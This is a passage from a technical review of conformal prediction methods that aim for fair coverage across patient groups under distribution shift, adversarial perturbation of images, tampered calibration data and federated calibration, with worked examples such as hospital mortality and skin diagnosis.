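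They found a similar problem in real data. They predicted deaths in intensive care from 106,488 records at 82 hospitals, and calibrated and tested at different hospitals. They split patients into two groups by whether a certain measurement, such as urine output, had been recorded, and took the larger of the two groups' deviations from 90% coverage. For logistic regression, per-group thresholds reduced this deviation from 4.0 points to 2.1 when all test hospitals were pooled, but by only 0.7 points when it was measured inside each hospital and then averaged. For gradient-boosted trees, the deviation inside hospitals grew by 0.2 points. Some of these figures are noisy, because 22 of the hospital groups had fewer than 40 patients.

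A shift that looks small overall can be large for a small group. Suppose the total variation distance between the old and new populations is 0.02, the group shares stay the same, and the whole change occurs within a group that makes up a tenth of patients. The distance within that group is then 0.02/0.1 = 0.2, and the group's coverage could fall from 90% to 70%.

### A robust threshold for each group

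The direct solution is to apply the calibration version of CAS separately to each group, setting each group's threshold from the worst-case scores of its own calibration images. The exchangeability argument then applies within each group, so coverage is at least 90% in every group under every permitted attack.

This works only if the attacker can't change which group the program assigns to a patient. Someone who alters a scan usually can't change the age in the hospital's records. But if the program infers the group from the scan, the attacker may be able to move a patient from a group with a high threshold to one with a low threshold. The program could guard against this by using the highest threshold of any group an attack could make it choose.

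Each group also needs enough examples to have a finite threshold. With attacks half as large as the noise (r/σ = 0.5), the one-copy method RCP1 requires 96.3% clean coverage, which raises the minimum from 9 examples per group to 26. For the 216 combinations of attributes in the nursery school applications, the total minimum rises from 1,944 examples to 5,616, even if they are spread evenly. Methods that use worst-case scores, such as CAS, add less to the minimum because they raise the scores and leave the calibration level almost unchanged.

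Groups several times larger than the minimum can still have unstable thresholds. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) compared shared and per-group thresholds, without any attack, for 12 groups defined by race and education. The smallest group, Black respondents with a college education, had 45 calibration cases, and per-group thresholds enlarged its average prediction set by 0.44 labels. In the largest group, which had 355 cases, they shrank the average set by 0.03 labels. A regularized version of the per-group method reduced the largest increase to 0.16 labels.

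Tampering with calibration data does the most damage when the attacker concentrates on one group. Suppose ten groups each have 100 calibration examples and a threshold at their own 91st-lowest score. If an attacker replaces the 20 highest scores in one group with very low ones, that group's threshold drops to what was originally its 71st-lowest score, and its coverage falls to 71/101, or about 70%. Overall coverage is still about 88%, the same as if the attacker had spread the changes evenly across the groups.

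The usual rank correction would require the 111th score out of 100, so every prediction set for that group would contain every label. A group needs at least 209 examples to tolerate 20 bad ones with a finite threshold. It needs about 560 if RCP1 is also used to protect against attacks on new images at r/σ = 0.5.

The developer can allow for a limited shift in the same way. Calibrating every group at 95% allows for a total variation shift of 0.05 and requires at least 19 examples per group. When only the inputs change, reweighting is less wasteful. *Calibrated Counterfactual Conformal Fairness* (2025) calculates separate weights within each group and gives a lower bound on each group's coverage. The bound weakens as the χ² divergence between the old and new populations grows.

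### When nobody knows which group a case comes from

*Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction* (Yang and Jin, 2026) removes the need to know a new case's group. The calibration data come from several labelled sources, such as hospitals or ethnic groups. For each candidate label, the method calculates a p-value from each source's calibration scores and takes the largest, a step called *max-p aggregation*. If "melanoma" has a p-value of 0.04 at one hospital and 0.15 at another, the larger value exceeds 0.1, so the label stays in a prediction set with a 90% coverage target.

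The resulting set is the union of the sets computed from each source separately. It therefore includes the second hospital's own set, which contains the right diagnosis with probability at least 90% for a patient from that hospital. The same is true of every other source. Coverage for a mixture of sources is a weighted average of the coverage for each source, so it is also at least 90%, whatever the proportions. This holds at every sample size, however much the sources differ. In the example with two hospitals and two groups, a developer could treat the four combinations as separate sources and guarantee at least 90% coverage in each.

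A union can be large, so Yang and Jin also work out which scores keep it small. Suppose that for an input, label A has probability 85%, B 8% and C 7% in the first source, while A has 85%, D 8% and C 7% in the second. Taking the most probable labels until their total reaches 90% gives {A, B} for the first source and {A, D} for the second. The union of these sets has three labels, but {A, C} has only two and covers 92% in both sources.

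They prove that, for a given input x, the smallest set with the target coverage in every source consists of the labels y for which

λ₁(x)·f₁(y | x) + … + λ_K(x)·f_K(y | x) > 1,

apart from labels for which the sum is exactly 1. Here f_k is the probability of the label in source k, and the weight λ_k is positive only for sources that the set covers at exactly the target rate. There is always at least one such source, so the set can't shrink without leaving some source short. In the example, equal weights rank C above B and D because C is plausible in both sources.

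In practice, the program estimates the probabilities and weights from training data and uses the negative of the sum as a common score for all sources. As the estimates approach the true values, the sets approach the minimum size. Bad estimates make the sets larger but don't affect the coverage guarantee, because max-p aggregation is valid for any score.

Yang and Jin tested this with a 90% target. In simulations with three sources and six classes, their sets were 34% smaller on average than the union of ordinary conformal sets, and coverage in the worst source stayed close to 90%. For numerical predictions, the intervals were about 22% narrower. On data for predicting wealth in urban and rural areas, calibrating on only one type of area gave coverage as low as about 60%, while their method stayed near the target in both. In the US medical survey that Romano and colleagues used, their method's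 coverage was about 90% for both white and non-white people, without using anyone's race at prediction time.

The guarantee doesn't extend to a source that was missing from the calibration data, or to one that has changed since. *Multi-source conformal prediction* (2026) instead allows the inputs to be distributed differently in the new population but assumes that the relation from input to label is the same everywhere, and its coverage guarantee is approximate.

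Max-p aggregation could also help against attacks. If each source's set is robust, their union covers every source under attack, and an attacker gains nothing by disguising a patient's group because the program never uses the group. However, the union is at least as large as the largest robust set from any source. Yang and Jin's experiments include no attacker, so it is unclear whether the union would be small enough to use.

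### When hospitals cannot share their records

The procedures above assume that one developer has all the calibration scores. *FedCF* (Srinivasan, Vadlamani and colleagues, 2025) adapts the fairness framework of Vadlamani and colleagues to federated calibration. The user chooses a limit c on how much groups may differ. With demographic parity and c = 0.1, for example, a favourable label may appear in one group's prediction sets at most 10 percentage points more often than in another's.

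For a proposed threshold, each hospital or other client counts how many of its examples from each group would have the label in their sets. The server adds up the counts. With the standard weights for clients, its bounds on the true rate in a group simplify to

A/(N + K) ≤ rate ≤ (A + K)/N,

where K is the number of clients, N is the group's total number of examples and A is how many of them would have the label. With four clients, 400 examples and 360 inclusions, the rate is between 89.1% and 91.0%. The server subtracts the lowest lower bound of any group from the highest upper bound, and looks for the lowest threshold at which the difference is no more than c. It never goes below the ordinary threshold, so overall coverage stays on target.

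Useful prediction sets require at least 2K/c examples for each combination of group and favourable label, where K is the number of clients. For c = 0.1, that is 80 examples with four clients and 960 with 48. The examples are counted across all clients, so a hospital with only a few patients from a group can still take part.

FedCF assumes *partial exchangeability*. Under this assumption, a new case comes from each client with a fixed probability, roughly proportional to the client's share of the calibration data, and is exchangeable with that client's calibration cases. Clients can differ from one another in any way, but their shares must stay the same and no client's data may drift. The limit on the difference between groups applies only to the combined population, so opposite gaps at two hospitals can cancel, as in You and colleagues' example.

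Stricter fairness limits produced larger prediction sets. When Srinivasan and colleagues predicted education levels from US census data with four regional clients, the average set held 4.0 labels at a limit of c = 0.2 and 5.0 at c = 0.1. Using each person's group at prediction time reduced these averages to 3.6 and 4.8. Replacing the bounds with point estimates also gave smaller sets, but the difference between groups sometimes exceeded the limit.

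They suggest adding Kang and colleagues' filter to protect against dishonest clients. But the filter can exclude honest hospitals with unusual patients, such as one that treats most of a minority group. Keeping every client is also risky, because a dishonest hospital that supplies 20 of a group's 80 examples can change the group's estimated rate by up to 25 percentage points.

### What stands in the way of joint guarantees

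Octadion and colleagues found that per-group thresholds widened the gap between the groups with the largest and smallest average set sizes in six of eight settings. Protection against attack could widen it further. In the earlier hospital example, raising clean coverage from 90% to 96.3% would increase the average set size for routine cases from 1.2 diagnoses to about 1.8. For complicated cases, it might increase from 4.0 to six or more if the last few points of coverage depend on rare diseases.

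Equal coverage and equal set size across groups generally conflict for any score, including a worst-case one, so no robust method can always deliver both. How much set sizes differ between groups in practice is unknown, because the main tests of smoothing methods average set sizes over all images. *Tilted Mondrian* (2026) uses set size across a range of error rates to judge how ambiguous cases are. Measuring set size this way for each group, with and without the robust method, would show which groups' sets grow most.

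A robust threshold for each group protects coverage for the groups the developer lists, but an attacker can target a different one. The crude solution for groups that make up at least a tenth of the population is 99% overall coverage, which would have to hold under attack. With RCP1 at r/σ = 0.5, this requires about 99.8% coverage on clean images and more than 400 calibration examples, and the prediction sets would be very large. Barber and colleagues' impossibility result means that no method can do much better for arbitrary groups. For a restricted collection of groups, we still lack a method that finds those most vulnerable to attack and gives them a robust guarantee.

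Max-p aggregation needs no group labels for new cases, but it needs them for the calibration data. Yang and Jin leave open what can be guaranteed when a program has inferred those labels. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) can use probabilities of membership instead. Its guarantee for an unobserved group requires that membership reveal nothing more about the score once the information the method uses is taken into account. If patients who belong to the group tend to have higher scores than non-members with the same estimated probability of membership, the method could cover members too rarely. Checking for this requires true group labels for at least a sample of cases, which the developer may not be allowed to collect.

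**Overlapping groups under shift.** If only the proportions of the groups change, the regression method of Gibbs, Cherian and Candès already applies. According to You and colleagues, it covers every covariate shift whose density ratio belongs to a chosen class of functions, which can include indicators for overlapping groups. For other covariate shifts, *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026) bounds the average deviation from the target coverage, but a small average can hide a large deviation in one group.

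Changes in the relation between input and label are harder to handle. Han and colleagues prove that prediction sets cannot be both valid and as small as possible without new labels or an assumption about the change. When new labels are available, Zhou and colleagues' method can guarantee coverage in partly overlapping groups defined by how reliable the old classifier seems. If labels keep arriving, Bastani and colleagues' online method covers overlapping groups even on adversarial sequences. The main obstacle is therefore a shortage of labelled cases from small groups after the shift.

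A hospital ultimately wants its doctors to make equally good decisions for every group, rather than coverage for its own sake, even when someone has altered the scans. Conformal risk control can't guarantee this directly, because it requires a loss that never rises as the prediction sets grow. The trials by Cresswell and colleagues suggest that people often do worse with larger sets, so adding labels for robustness could lower doctors' accuracy. "Learn then test" allows losses that rise and fall, but the developer would need data on how doctors decide at each setting, for each group, with and without an attack. Those data are missing, as is a method that stays valid when doctors change how they use the sets. A hospital could begin collecting the data without risk to patients by having doctors review old cases with confirmed diagnoses.
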